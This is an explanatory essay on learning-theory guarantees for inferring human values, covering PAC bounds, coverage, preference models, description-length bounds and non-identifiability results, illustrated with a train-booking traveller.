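# Structural assumptions that would make human values learnable with guarantees

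## What it means to learn someone's values with a guarantee

Value learning is the problem of building an AI system that infers what a person values from evidence and then acts on what it infers. The evidence usually consists of demonstrations (the person performs the task), comparisons (the person picks the better of two results) or ratings (the person scores each result). A guarantee is a mathematical proof that a learning method will reach a stated accuracy after a stated amount of evidence. Because no method can learn an arbitrary set of values from limited evidence, every such proof rests on a structural assumption, which restricts either what the person's values could be or how those values affect what the person says and does.

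AI systems already learn from human feedback. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method from TAMER, an early system in which people scored an agent's actions one by one, to work in 2017 in which people compared stretches of an agent's play in Atari games. Chatbot developers now collect comparisons between pairs of written answers, fit a model of the raters' preferences, and train the chatbot to score well by that model. Copying what people do would be simpler, but *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on the theoretical version of the problem, points out that imitation can at best match human performance. A system that had learned what people care about could pursue it more capably than they can.

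### The basic terms

Suppose a traveller wants software to book her train journeys. A *reward function* is a rule that represents what she values by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. It might give 7 to the direct morning train and 3 to the one with two changes. The *reward class* is the set of reward functions that the software treats as possible before seeing any data. If the software weighs only fare and duration, its reward class holds one function for each rate at which she might trade minutes for money. *Realisability* is the assumption that her true reward function is in the reward class, and it fails if she also cares about the view.

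A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does, or how likely it is to take each action, in each situation. Lambert's example is a thermostat that turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. A *reference policy* is an existing model whose outputs are the starting point for learning or selection, such as a booking app that already proposes journeys. In chatbot training, it is the language model before the feedback stage, and developers commonly penalise the new model for diverging from it.

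*Coverage* is the condition that the reference policy produces acceptable outputs with at least some fixed probability. If one in ten of the app's proposals suits the traveller, then twenty independent proposals include at least one suitable proposal with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a form of coverage is necessary and sufficient for this method to succeed.

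A single number per option captures little about a person. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that a preference ordering leaves out inner conflict, changes of mind and the reasons behind a preference. Sotala cites an experiment in which children pointed at one of two trays, knowing that they would receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often pointed at the fuller tray anyway, and it would be odd to conclude that they valued having fewer treats. The reasons behind a preference matter when circumstances change. American law once gave landowners everything above their land, without limit, and the arrival of aircraft forced a decision that the old preference could not have settled without the reasons behind it. These objections concern what a reward function can represent, whereas the theorems assume that a reward function exists.

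### The PAC guarantee

Learning theorists have a standard form for a guarantee, which they call "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, define it for yes-or-no questions. Let h be the rule that the learner produces, and let err(h) be the probability that h answers a fresh question wrongly, where fresh questions come from the same source as the ones in the training data. A class is PAC learnable if there is a learning method, and a number m(ε, δ) for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, such that whenever realisability holds and the learner has at least m(ε, δ) independent answers,

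Pr[ err(h) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error is at most ε. The smallest number of questions that achieves this, m(ε, δ), is the *sample complexity*. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a learner that asks the traveller enough questions has at least a 99% chance of learning a rule that mispredicts at most one in twenty of her future answers.

Neither tolerance can be zero. The sample might by chance repeat the same question, so the learner must be allowed to fail with probability δ. Even a representative sample can miss fine detail, so the learned rule must be allowed an error of ε. The number m(ε, δ) must also suffice for every source of questions and every person whose values fall in the class. Someone can therefore compute it before meeting the traveller, which distinguishes a guarantee from a good track record. A weaker variant, agnostic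 PAC learning, drops realisability and bounds the error only relative to the best rule in the class, so the learned rule may be poor if the best one is.

When the data are comparisons, the learner also needs a *choice model*, an assumed link from a person's reward function to the choices they make, including their mistakes. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, the chance that the person prefers A is

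P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the person picks A about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%. A difference of 3 raises the probability to 95%, and a difference of 0 gives an even chance. People therefore err most often when a mistake loses them the least reward. This is plausible, but whether real judgments follow the formula needs to be tested by experiment.

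### Predicting, recovering and acting

A guarantee about values can bound different quantities. A *prediction* guarantee bounds how often the learner mispredicts the person's answers in cases like those it has already seen. A *recovery* guarantee bounds the distance between the learned reward function and the true one. A *low-regret* guarantee bounds *regret*, which is how much value, measured by the person's true reward function, is lost when a system acts on the learned one. The PAC definition above is a prediction guarantee, but someone who hands decisions to an AI system wants low regret.

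Predicting someone's values accurately on average does not guarantee good choices, because a learner that picks the option it rates highest can pick one it has badly overrated. Suppose a learner estimates the rewards of 1,000 trains, each between 0 and 1. It values 999 of them perfectly, and the best of these is worth 0.9. The remaining train is worth 0, but the learner rates it at 1. The mean squared error is only 0.001, yet software that books the highest-rated train picks the worthless one every time and loses 0.9 compared with the best choice.

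A more careful way of choosing helps only so far. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a system that starts from a reference policy and has a learned reward with a known mean squared error on that policy's outputs. They measure coverage by a coefficient C. If the ideal behaviour is to give one particular response, and the reference policy gives it with probability p, then C = 1/p. For C of 16 or more, they prove that every algorithm faces some case in which its regret is at least

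¼ · √(C × mean squared error).

If the app proposes each of the 1,000 trains equally often, C for the best train is 1,000 and the bound is 0.25, a quarter of the scale, although the typical rating error is only about 0.03. A cautious algorithm that distrusts outlying ratings avoids the overrated train in the timetable, but it chooses a worse train whenever the outlier really is the best one. Overrated options also get chosen in practice. When Huang and colleagues applied best-of-N sampling to school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the learned reward model still gave the chosen answers high scores.

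The data can also mislead when most of the comparisons do not bear on the decision. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives a four-option example that can be restated with train journeys. Suppose overnight travel is worth −1 to the traveller and a café car is worth +0.1, so the best option is a day train with a café. The learner sees n comparisons. All but one are between an overnight train with a café and an overnight train without. The last is between an overnight train and a day train, neither with a café. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she has about a 27% chance of picking the overnight train there. If she does, the reward function that best fits the data gives overnight travel a positive value, and the learner books her an overnight train, a loss of at least one unit compared with the best option. The average loss stays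 above 0.1 for any n over 500, even though the learner predicts her answers well on nearly every comparison of the kind it was shown.

Low regret depends on the decision rule as well as the data. A "pessimistic" learner marks down options whose rewards the data leave uncertain. Given the same data, its loss in this example shrinks towards zero as n grows. It learns from the many café comparisons that a café is worth having, and it can apply this to day trains. It has only one answer about night travel, so it does not rely on that answer when booking.

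Recovering the reward function would make it possible to act well, but tasks often require less. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that uncertainty among reward functions is harmless for a given use if all the remaining candidates lead to the same result there. When the use changes, those candidates can lead to different results. Suppose a connection arrives early half the time and late half the time. One reward function gives +1 for early and −1 for late, and another gives −5 for early and +5 for late. Both average zero, so both lead to the same bookings, and no number of demonstrations on this line can distinguish them. If engineering works then make the connection always late, its value becomes −1 under the first function and +5 under the second.

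Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. A reward function that perfectly fits the old demonstrations can assign any expected reward in situations where the new environment behaves differently. The result requires that rewards depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself, as they usually do when people decide whether to take a train.

Even a low-regret guarantee may be too weak when mistakes are very harmful. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a bound on average regret still allows individual errors. One failure in a thousand would be acceptable when booking trains but not when setting drug doses.

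### Why learning needs an assumption

Learning someone's values with a guarantee requires assumptions because, if the answers to questions about those values are unrelated, the answers a learner has seen don't help it predict the rest. Suppose there are N yes-or-no questions about what someone values, and no answer constrains any other. Then there are 2^N possible value functions, or 1,048,576 when N = 20. Ten answers rule out all but 1,024 of them. Of those, exactly 512 give "yes" on the eleventh question and 512 give "no", and every other unseen question splits them evenly too. Any prediction about an unseen question is therefore wrong under half of the remaining value functions. Averaged over those functions, the learner's error on unseen questions is one half, so under at least one of them it does no better than tossing a coin.

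Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David turn this count into the "no free lunch" theorem. For any learning method, if the number of training answers m is less than half the number of possible questions, there is a source of questions, and a rule that answers all of them correctly, for which the learner has at least a 1 in 7 chance of ending with an error of 1/8 or more. Their proof uses 2m equally likely questions, of which the learner sees at most half. For any unseen question, they sort the possible rules into pairs that differ only on that question. Both rules in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same prediction for both and is wrong for exactly one. The average error is therefore at least 1/2 on the unseen questions, which are at least half of the total, and at least 1/4 overall. An average that high requires errors of 1/8 or more at least one time in seven. If there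 are infinitely many possible questions, the argument applies at every sample size, so the class of all possible rules is not PAC learnable.

Values that defeat one learner can still be learned by another whose class is small and contains the right rule. Suppose each of the 20 questions asks whether the traveller would pay for one of 20 trains with different fares. If she accepts every train up to some price limit and rejects the rest, only 21 value functions are possible, and five well-chosen questions identify hers. The assumption lets the learner infer the other fifteen answers. If it is false, and she would pay for an expensive sleeper but refuse some cheaper trains, the learner still stops after five questions, confident in the wrong value function. Enlarging the reward class makes realisability a safer assumption but slows learning. If the class includes every value function, realisability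 is certain, but the guarantee is lost.

### Too many candidates, and candidates no data can separate

The counting argument describes a shortage of data, which asking the traveller all 20 questions would fix. But some kinds of data might not single out the true reward function even in unlimited amounts. Learning theorists call this the problem of *identifiability*.

Rescaling is the simplest example of the problem. Doubling every number in a reward function changes neither the ranking of options nor the best choice in any situation. Skalse and colleagues show that neither error-free comparisons nor perfectly optimal behaviour can distinguish a reward function from its double, no matter how much of either the learner collects. This does not matter for booking one person's trains, because the same trains rank highest under both functions.

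Other ambiguities of this kind do matter. Suppose error-free comparisons reveal only how a traveller ranks three journeys. Rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 fit that ranking, and so do 0, 1 and 10. The traveller is then offered either the middle journey for certain or an even chance of the best and the worst. The middle journey is worth 1 under both sets of rewards, but the gamble is worth 0.75 under the first and 5 under the second, so the gamble is the better choice only under the second. The data can also fail to separate a person's goals from their mistakes, since the same choice may be a good step towards one goal or a blunder in pursuit of another.

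A person's mistakes can help the learner find the scale of their rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, doubling the rewards in the earlier example turns a difference of 1 into a difference of 2, and the chance of choosing A rises from 73% to 88%. With enough repeated comparisons, the learner can estimate this chance and infer the scale from it. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, and that many other kinds of error would not reveal the scale. The learner must also know how error-prone the person is, because someone with doubled rewards and a correspondingly greater tendency to make mistakes would give the same answers with the same frequencies as before.

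If there are too many candidates, more data or a smaller class solves the problem. If the data cannot separate the candidates, more data of the same kind does not help. The learner then needs either a different kind of evidence, such as behaviour in several environments, or an assumption that rules some candidates out. *What is ambitious value learning?* isolates this second problem by assuming that the learner has unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including people's reactions to any simulated situation. This removes practical problems, such as acting before the learning has finished, but leaves open how to infer a person's true values from their behaviour.

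The existing proofs rely mainly on six assumptions. The values may belong to a class that is finite or described by a fixed number of parameters, so that a manageable number of answers is enough to choose within it. They may have a short description, so the learner can justifiably favour simple candidates over complicated ones. They may depend only on a known list of *features*, which are measurable properties of an option such as a train's fare or the number of lives a policy saves. They may vary smoothly, so that similar outcomes have similar value and an answer about one case helps the learner judge similar cases. People may choose according to a known model, such as Bradley–Terry, which lets the learner infer rewards from imperfect choices. Finally, an existing AI model may already produce acceptable outputs often enough that the learner only has to pick them out.

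## Assuming the values belong to a finite or finite-dimensional class

The simplest way to make values learnable is to assume that the person's true reward function is on a finite list. The traveller's software might hold a million candidates, each with a different trade-off between fare, duration and number of changes. The number of examples it needs then grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

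### The finite-class bound

Let R be the reward class and |R| the number of candidates in it. Suppose the traveller answers questions of the form "would you take this train?" without error, and every candidate predicts an answer to every question. The learner picks any candidate that fits all the answers so far.

Call a candidate bad if it mispredicts more than a fraction ε of her answers. A bad candidate fits one random answer with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent answers with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class contains at most |R| bad candidates, and the chance that at least one of them fits everything is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, |R| · e^(−εm). This is at most δ when

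m ≥ (ln|R| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The true reward function fits every answer, so the learner always has a function to pick. Any function it picks meets the PAC guarantee for ε and δ.

For a million candidate reward functions and ε = δ = 0.05, ln|R| is 13.8 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so about 336 examples are enough. A trillion candidates would require only 276 more. The best argument for the assumption is that a designer who is unsure which reward functions to include can add a great many with only a modest increase in the number of examples.

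Any reward function that a computer can store belongs to a finite class, because computer memory has finitely many states. A reward model with 7 billion parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2^(224 billion) possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 155 billion, so at the same tolerances the bound is about 3.1 trillion examples. A person answering one question per second nonstop would need about 98,000 years to provide them. The guarantee is therefore useless, even though the class is finite and may contain the person's true reward function. The bound gives a number of examples that is always enough, so a large model may do well with far fewer, but the finiteness of the class would not explain that success.

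### Learning from demonstrations

The derivation above works because the traveller's answers can contradict any bad candidate. Demonstrations are less informative. When she books a train, the learner finds out only that this train was acceptable. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees a series of questions, each paired with a correct answer, and must then answer a new question correctly. Developers create the same situation when they train a language model on answers written by experts.

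A theorist can restrict either the demonstrator or the reward function. A finite demonstrator class restricts everything about how the demonstrator chooses, including how she picks among equally good options. A finite reward class restricts only which answers are correct. Joshi and colleagues show that the finite reward class is the weaker assumption if the demonstrations are always correct. Any finite demonstrator class can be converted into a reward class of the same size or smaller by giving each demonstrator a reward function that accepts exactly the answers she might give. A policy that does well by the real demonstrator's constructed reward function also does well by the true one. The reverse conversion fails because a single reward function is compatible with infinitely many demonstrators. For example, if two trains suit a traveller equally, she might take the earlier one 10% of the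 time, 50%, or any other fraction.

The difference matters because the standard training method, likelihood maximisation, picks the policy that makes the demonstrated answers most probable. This works well for a small demonstrator class, but it can fail even when the reward class has only two members. Suppose only direct trains are acceptable under one candidate reward, and all trains are acceptable under the other. The traveller wants direct trains and always books them. Both candidates fit her bookings, however many she makes, so the learner may book an indirect train on a route it has not seen.

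Assuming that she chooses uniformly at random among acceptable trains favours the stricter candidate, but this can also fail. Suppose 20 trains run each day. The true candidate accepts eleven of them, a false one accepts ten, and only one train is on both lists. If the traveller always takes the shared train, each choice has probability 1/11 under the true candidate and 1/10 under the false one, so likelihood maximisation selects the false one. If the learner then chooses uniformly at random from the false list, on average nine in ten of its bookings are unacceptable to her.

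Voting avoids both failures. The learner can give the answer that the largest number of remaining candidates accept, then delete every candidate that rejects the demonstrated answer. A simple majority vote is slow, however. For some classes it makes almost |R|/2 mistakes, or about half a million for a list of a million. Joshi and colleagues reduce this to a logarithm by weighting the votes:

1. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1.
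2. For each question, the learner gives the answer whose accepting candidates have the greatest total weight.
3. The learner sees the demonstrated answer and deletes every candidate that rejects it.
4. Among the remaining candidates, the learner doubles the weight of each one that rejects the learner's own answer.

The learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct. Suppose there are ten candidates of weight 1. Six accept the train the learner proposes and five accept the train the traveller takes, including three that accept both. The learner deletes the five candidates that don't accept the traveller's train and doubles the weight of the two that accept only hers. The three that accept both keep their weight, so the total falls from 10 to 7.

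The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one, so the learner deletes at least as much weight as it adds. The true candidate accepts every demonstration, so the learner never deletes it, and its weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total of |R|. Therefore M ≤ log₂|R|. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many questions it faces.

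This yields a low-regret guarantee for fresh questions. As in the finite-class bound, a constant times (ln|R| + ln(1/δ))/ε demonstrations suffice, but the constants in the proof raise this to several thousand for a million candidates. If the demonstrator is imperfect, the learner can still come within ε of the demonstrator's average reward, but the number of demonstrations may grow as 1/ε². A direct implementation also has to store one weight per candidate, which is easy for a million candidates but impossible for 2^(224 billion).

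### Allowing several responses

A learner needs fewer imperfect demonstrations if it may give several responses and only the best one counts. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that with two or more responses the number of demonstrations needed grows only as 1/ε, however poor the demonstrator is. They explain the improvement with a case in which one of two answers is acceptable and the demonstrator gives it slightly more than half the time. A learner limited to one answer must detect this small bias, which takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, while a learner allowed two can give both answers without knowing which is better.

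Additional responses also reduce the cost of a long list. With k responses, it is enough to have

m ≥ (3 ln|R| / ln k + 3 ln(1/δ) + 1) / ε.

For a million candidates at ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 1,400 demonstrations with two responses and 560 with ten. A larger k may not reduce the number of demonstrations if one learned policy has to do well under every candidate reward function at once. Someone also still has to choose among the responses. The traveller can choose when an app shows her two trains, but software that books for her has to pick one, so it again has to detect the small bias.

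### Reward functions with continuous parameters

The value that the traveller puts on a saved minute could be any number in a range, so a realistic reward class is often infinite even if it has few parameters. One way to make it finite is to round the parameters to a grid. A fine grid leaves many candidates, but rounding to a coarse one adds a small loss at every decision. Even with the best grid spacing, the total loss grows with the logarithm of the number of decisions.

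Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, removes this growth by using one weighted vote over grids of every fineness. Candidates on coarse grids limit the number of large losses, and candidates on finer grids limit the number of small ones. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known quantities, the total loss over any number of decisions is at most about (4.6d + 3) times an upper limit on the loss from a single decision. For ten quantities, that is about 49 times the limit. No method can do much better in general, because for some classes with d parameters every learner has an expected total loss of at least d/2.

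The number of parameters therefore replaces the ln|R| in the bound for a finite list, and the number of bits per parameter no longer matters. With 7 billion parameters, however, the bound is still in the billions. The voting method also takes a lot of computation. Dewasurendra shows that it is fast when the reward functions vary along a single parameter, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

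### The alignment dimension

Some classes can't be described with any fixed number of parameters, and whether they are learnable can depend on the kind of evidence. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be restated with three trains, A, B and C, on each of infinitely many routes. All candidates but one accept train A on every route, together with either B or C depending on the route. The exceptional candidate accepts B and C everywhere and never accepts A. The software can act well after asking the traveller a single question, "Would you take train A?" If she says yes, it books A everywhere, and if she says no, it books B everywhere. But if it only sees her bookings and she never books train A, they fit both the exceptional candidate and an ordinary one, and no number of bookings is enough for the software to learn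 to act well.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives the exact condition for learnability when the learner sees labelled responses. The paper assumes that every response is either acceptable (reward 1) or unacceptable (reward 0), and that the reference policy has a fixed level of coverage. The learner trains on questions with k responses each, labelled as acceptable or not. It then receives k responses to a new question and must select an acceptable one.

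Their condition uses a measure of the reward class called the *alignment dimension*. Given d pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same question, there are 2^d ways to name one response in each pair as the good one. The class *shatters* the pairs if, for each of these ways, it contains a reward function that accepts the named response and rejects the other in all d pairs. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs, or infinity if there is no largest d.

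Suppose the traveller accepts every train up to some price limit, and her limit on one route is unrelated to her limit on any other. With infinitely many routes, no finite amount of data lets the learner predict which trains she would accept on a new route. But the alignment dimension is 0, because the more expensive of two trains on the same route is acceptable only if the cheaper one is, so the class cannot shatter even one pair. The learner needs no training data, because the cheapest train on offer is acceptable if any is. If, on one unknown route, she instead rejects trains below some price, the dimension rises to 1. Either train in any single pair could then be the only acceptable one, but no two pairs can vary independently.

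Now suppose that there are infinitely many routes with two trains each, that exactly one train on each route suits her, and that the class contains every combination of preferences. The class then shatters arbitrarily large sets of these pairs, so its dimension is infinite, and labels from a thousand routes don't help predict which train suits her on the next.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu prove that a class is learnable in their setting if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. Their learner first learns to tell which response in a pair is acceptable when only one is. It then compares every pair of responses and selects the response with the most wins. Suppose at least one response is acceptable, B are unacceptable, and every comparison between an acceptable and an unacceptable response comes out right. Each acceptable response then wins at least B comparisons. An unacceptable response can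 beat only the other unacceptable ones, so it wins at most B − 1, and the selected response must be acceptable.

The tournament can succeed only if at least one response is acceptable. At a coverage of 0.1, a sample of 30 responses includes an acceptable one at least 95% of the time. The full guarantee splits the 5% error allowance equally between having no acceptable response and selecting wrongly, so it requires (1/0.1) × ln(2/0.05) responses, which rounds up to 37. These form 666 pairs, and to keep the chance of an error on any of them within 2.5%, the comparison rule may be wrong on at most about one random pair in 27,000. The number of training questions in the proof therefore grows as k²/ε, where k is the number of responses and ε is the error allowance, multiplied by the dimension and by logarithmic factors.

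The theorem's "if and only if" result is proved only for binary rewards, which cannot distinguish an adequate response from an excellent one. Hanneke, Wang and Xu leave the extension to graded rewards and pairwise preferences open. The theorem also assumes that the labels are free of error, that the true reward function is in the class, and that the reference policy reaches the required coverage on essentially every question.

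### Many objectives and many people

So far the learner has dealt with one person and one reward function. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how the resources required grow when N agents, some human and some AI, must agree on M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and private information about the state. They exchange messages until, for every objective, their expected scores are within ε of each other with high probability.

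Nayebi proves that in some cases any method of communication needs on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. A higher bound, M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)), applies to a narrower family of methods, in which the agents first settle on shared starting beliefs and no single bit changes the likelihood of any state by more than a fixed factor. Here ν measures how far apart their beliefs are at the start. Ideal reasoners can always reach agreement eventually, and Nayebi gives a method that takes on the order of M·N²·D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

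Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and recommends that people settle on a small set of values for AI systems to share. The bounds support this conclusion only if the number of objectives or states is enormous. The first bound grows only in proportion to M, so moving from ten objectives to a thousand multiplies it by 100. It becomes prohibitively large if people need, say, a separate objective for every state of the world, which a structural assumption about values can rule out. The number of states is harder to limit, since twenty independent yes-or-no facts already produce more than a million. The objectives are also fixed at the outset, and the agents disagree only about how well the world satisfies them, so the bounds don't measure how hard it is to learn what a person values.

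### Whether the true values are on the list

The learning proofs depend on realisability, and finiteness gives no reason to think that it holds. In the weighted vote, for example, the growing weight of the true candidate limits the number of mistakes, so the limit no longer holds if the true candidate is missing from the class.

Suppose the traveller avoids one train company because it mistreats its staff, but all million candidates consider only fare, duration and changes. Her choices may eventually contradict every candidate, which would at least reveal the problem. But if that company runs few of the trains in the training data, some candidate may fit all of her choices, and the software will book her on the company's trains when it expands to new routes. Adding another million candidates based on the same three features would not help. A model with billions of parameters might be able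 to represent her objection, but the finite-class bound would require trillions of examples. The bound also treats all candidates alike, although a learner could give simpler ones more weight from the start.

It is also unclear where a suitable list of candidate reward functions would come from. Joshi and colleagues leave open which reward class developers should use in practice, because pretraining a language model produces a policy, not a set of candidate reward functions.

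## Assuming the values have a short description

A learner that favours simple reward functions can treat every reward function a computer could calculate as possible, instead of starting from a finite list of candidates. It demands more evidence before it accepts a more complicated function. The number of answers it needs then depends on how long the traveller's true reward function is when written down.

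### Description length

The *description length* of a reward function, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that calculates it. The rule "accept any train under £40" can be written as a short program. If the traveller's verdicts on a million trains were unrelated, the shortest program would usually have to list them all, which would take about a million bits.

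The length of a description depends on the programming language. A program written in one language will run in another if it comes with a translator, so changing the language changes any description's length by at most the length of the translator. That limit is the same for all reward functions, but it can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that someone could design a language in which the program for one chosen answer is the single character "0" and every other program is enormous. Theorists have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest program, so in practice researchers look for a short one and treat its length as an upper limit on the shortest length.

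### The Occam bound

Occam's razor is the maxim that simpler hypotheses are preferable. A version for machine learning goes back to a paper by Blumer and colleagues. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), they gave each hypothesis a string of bits as its code. Only about 2^n hypotheses can have codes of n bits or fewer, so a hypothesis with a short code belongs to a small class.

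The finite-class proof extends to infinitely many candidates in this way. Before any data arrive, give each candidate h a code of |h| bits, such that no code is the beginning of another. The sum of 2^(−|h|) over all candidates is then at most 1. Allow candidate h a share δ · 2^(−|h|) of the total failure probability δ. Setting this share equal to e^(−εm), the earlier limit on the chance that a bad candidate fits m answers, gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all m answers satisfies

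err(h) ≤ (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If the true reward function has a code of L bits, the shortest candidate that fits the answers has at most L bits, so (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε answers are enough. At ε = δ = 0.05, each extra bit requires about 14 more answers. A 20-bit reward function needs about 340 answers and a 1,000-bit one about 14,000. The learner does not need to know L beforehand. If it finds a 1,000-bit rule that fits 20,000 answers, the bound limits that rule's error to 3.5%.

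Real answers contain mistakes, and there may be no short rule that fits them all. A similar proof then limits the gap between a rule's error rate on the answers seen and its error rate on fresh ones to

√((|h| ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

Both proofs work for any code, even one that gives short codes to absurd reward functions, so they are no evidence that simple hypotheses tend to be true. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that a learner should still trade some fit for simplicity. When the class is small, a rule's success on past data reliably indicates success on new data, and the learner can also see when the rule fails. A complicated rule can fit the traveller's past answers by luck. On this view, a learner can prefer short descriptions without assuming that her values have one. A designer does need that assumption to promise that a stated number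 of answers will be enough.

The Occam bound guarantees only accurate prediction. If the data are the traveller's choices, an accurate rule must predict her mistakes too. It can do so without identifying which choices are mistakes, but an AI system that acts for her needs that information.

### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a preference for simplicity can supply that difference. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. The learner already knows π exactly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation cannot help it. Its only task is to choose among the compatible pairs.

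Suppose the traveller packs a gym bag every evening and stays in bed every morning. Most people would say that she wants to exercise but lacks the willpower. This explanation corresponds to a reward function and a planner, together called the reasonable pair. The reward function might give 1 for going to the gym with her kit and 0 for everything else, and the planner would look ahead in the evening but choose the easiest option in the morning. At least four other pairs produce exactly the same behaviour.

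| Pair | What she values | How she chooses | What an AI serving her would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | A workout with her kit | Plans ahead in the evening, takes the easy option in the morning | Help her get to the gym |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Packs the bag and stays in bed whatever her values are | Anything at all |
| Greedy | Packing the bag, staying in bed | Takes the most rewarding next action | Pack the bag and switch off the alarm |
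| Anti-greedy | Not packing, not staying in bed | Takes the least rewarding next action | Hide the bag and send her to the gym |
| Sign-flipped | Avoiding workouts | Plans in the evening for the outcome she likes least, takes the easy option in the morning | Cancel her gym membership |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate, and they construct them for any policy π:

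- The indifferent pair combines a reward of 0 everywhere with a planner that ignores its input and always puts out π.
- The greedy pair uses a reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever action π takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. Its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The anti-greedy pair uses −R_π and a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

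The sign-flipped pair is constructed from the reasonable one. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then applies p to the result. Given −R, −p recovers R and produces p(R), the original policy.

The indifferent planner produces π whatever reward function it is given, so the traveller's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

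This ignorance can lead to high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt Everitt and colleagues' theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy an AI follows, there is a compatible reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies, and call that gap G. If the AI's policy falls short of the best policy by a under R, it beats the worst one by G − a. Under −R the worst policy becomes the best, so the AI's regret is G − a. Since a and G − a add up to G, at least one of them must be G/2 or more.

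### Why the degenerate pairs are nearly the simplest

Learners usually escape results of this kind by favouring simple hypotheses, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this does not exclude the degenerate pairs. They start with the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair. They add an instruction that applies the planner to the reward function, which yields the traveller's policy. They then add an instruction that wraps the policy in a planner that ignores its input, and attach a reward of zero. The resulting program outputs the indifferent pair and is only a few instructions longer than the one they started with. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs need similarly short additions, such as a loop that finds the action with the highest reward.

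They call a programming language *c-reasonable* if these conversions never add more than c bits. In such a language, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the shortest compatible pair. The sign-flipped pair is also within c bits of the reasonable one, because the conversion only adds two minus signs and applying it again undoes it. They prove these results for c-reasonable languages. The claim that c is small in ordinary programming languages is informal, but easy to believe.

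Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones would barely affect the indifferent planner, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours a reward of zero, and limiting only that of the planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could still treat the traveller as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

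So far the reasonable pair might still be the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not even close, in which case a learner that favours simplicity would actively prefer a degenerate pair. They call this an informal proposition (their Conjecture 9) and support it with three arguments:

1. A reasonable pair has to specify every human bias in numerical detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner must reproduce such differences and classify them as errors.
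2. Judgments about what counts as an error vary. American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people who heard an argument about the rational way to gamble sometimes changed their minds. Choosing one reasonable pair therefore takes information that the behaviour does not contain.
3. Philosophers and economists have searched for a simple way to read people's goals from their behaviour for a very long time, without success.

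### Whether the reasonable pair could be the shortest

These arguments make it likely that the reasonable pair is long. But the conjecture requires it to be longer than the shortest program for the traveller's behaviour, and that program may be very long too. Suppose the most compact way to generate everything she does is to simulate what she wants and how she plans. Every degenerate pair has to contain a description of her behaviour, so each would contain the reasonable pair plus a wrapper. A learner that chose the shortest pair would therefore choose the reasonable one. This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove.

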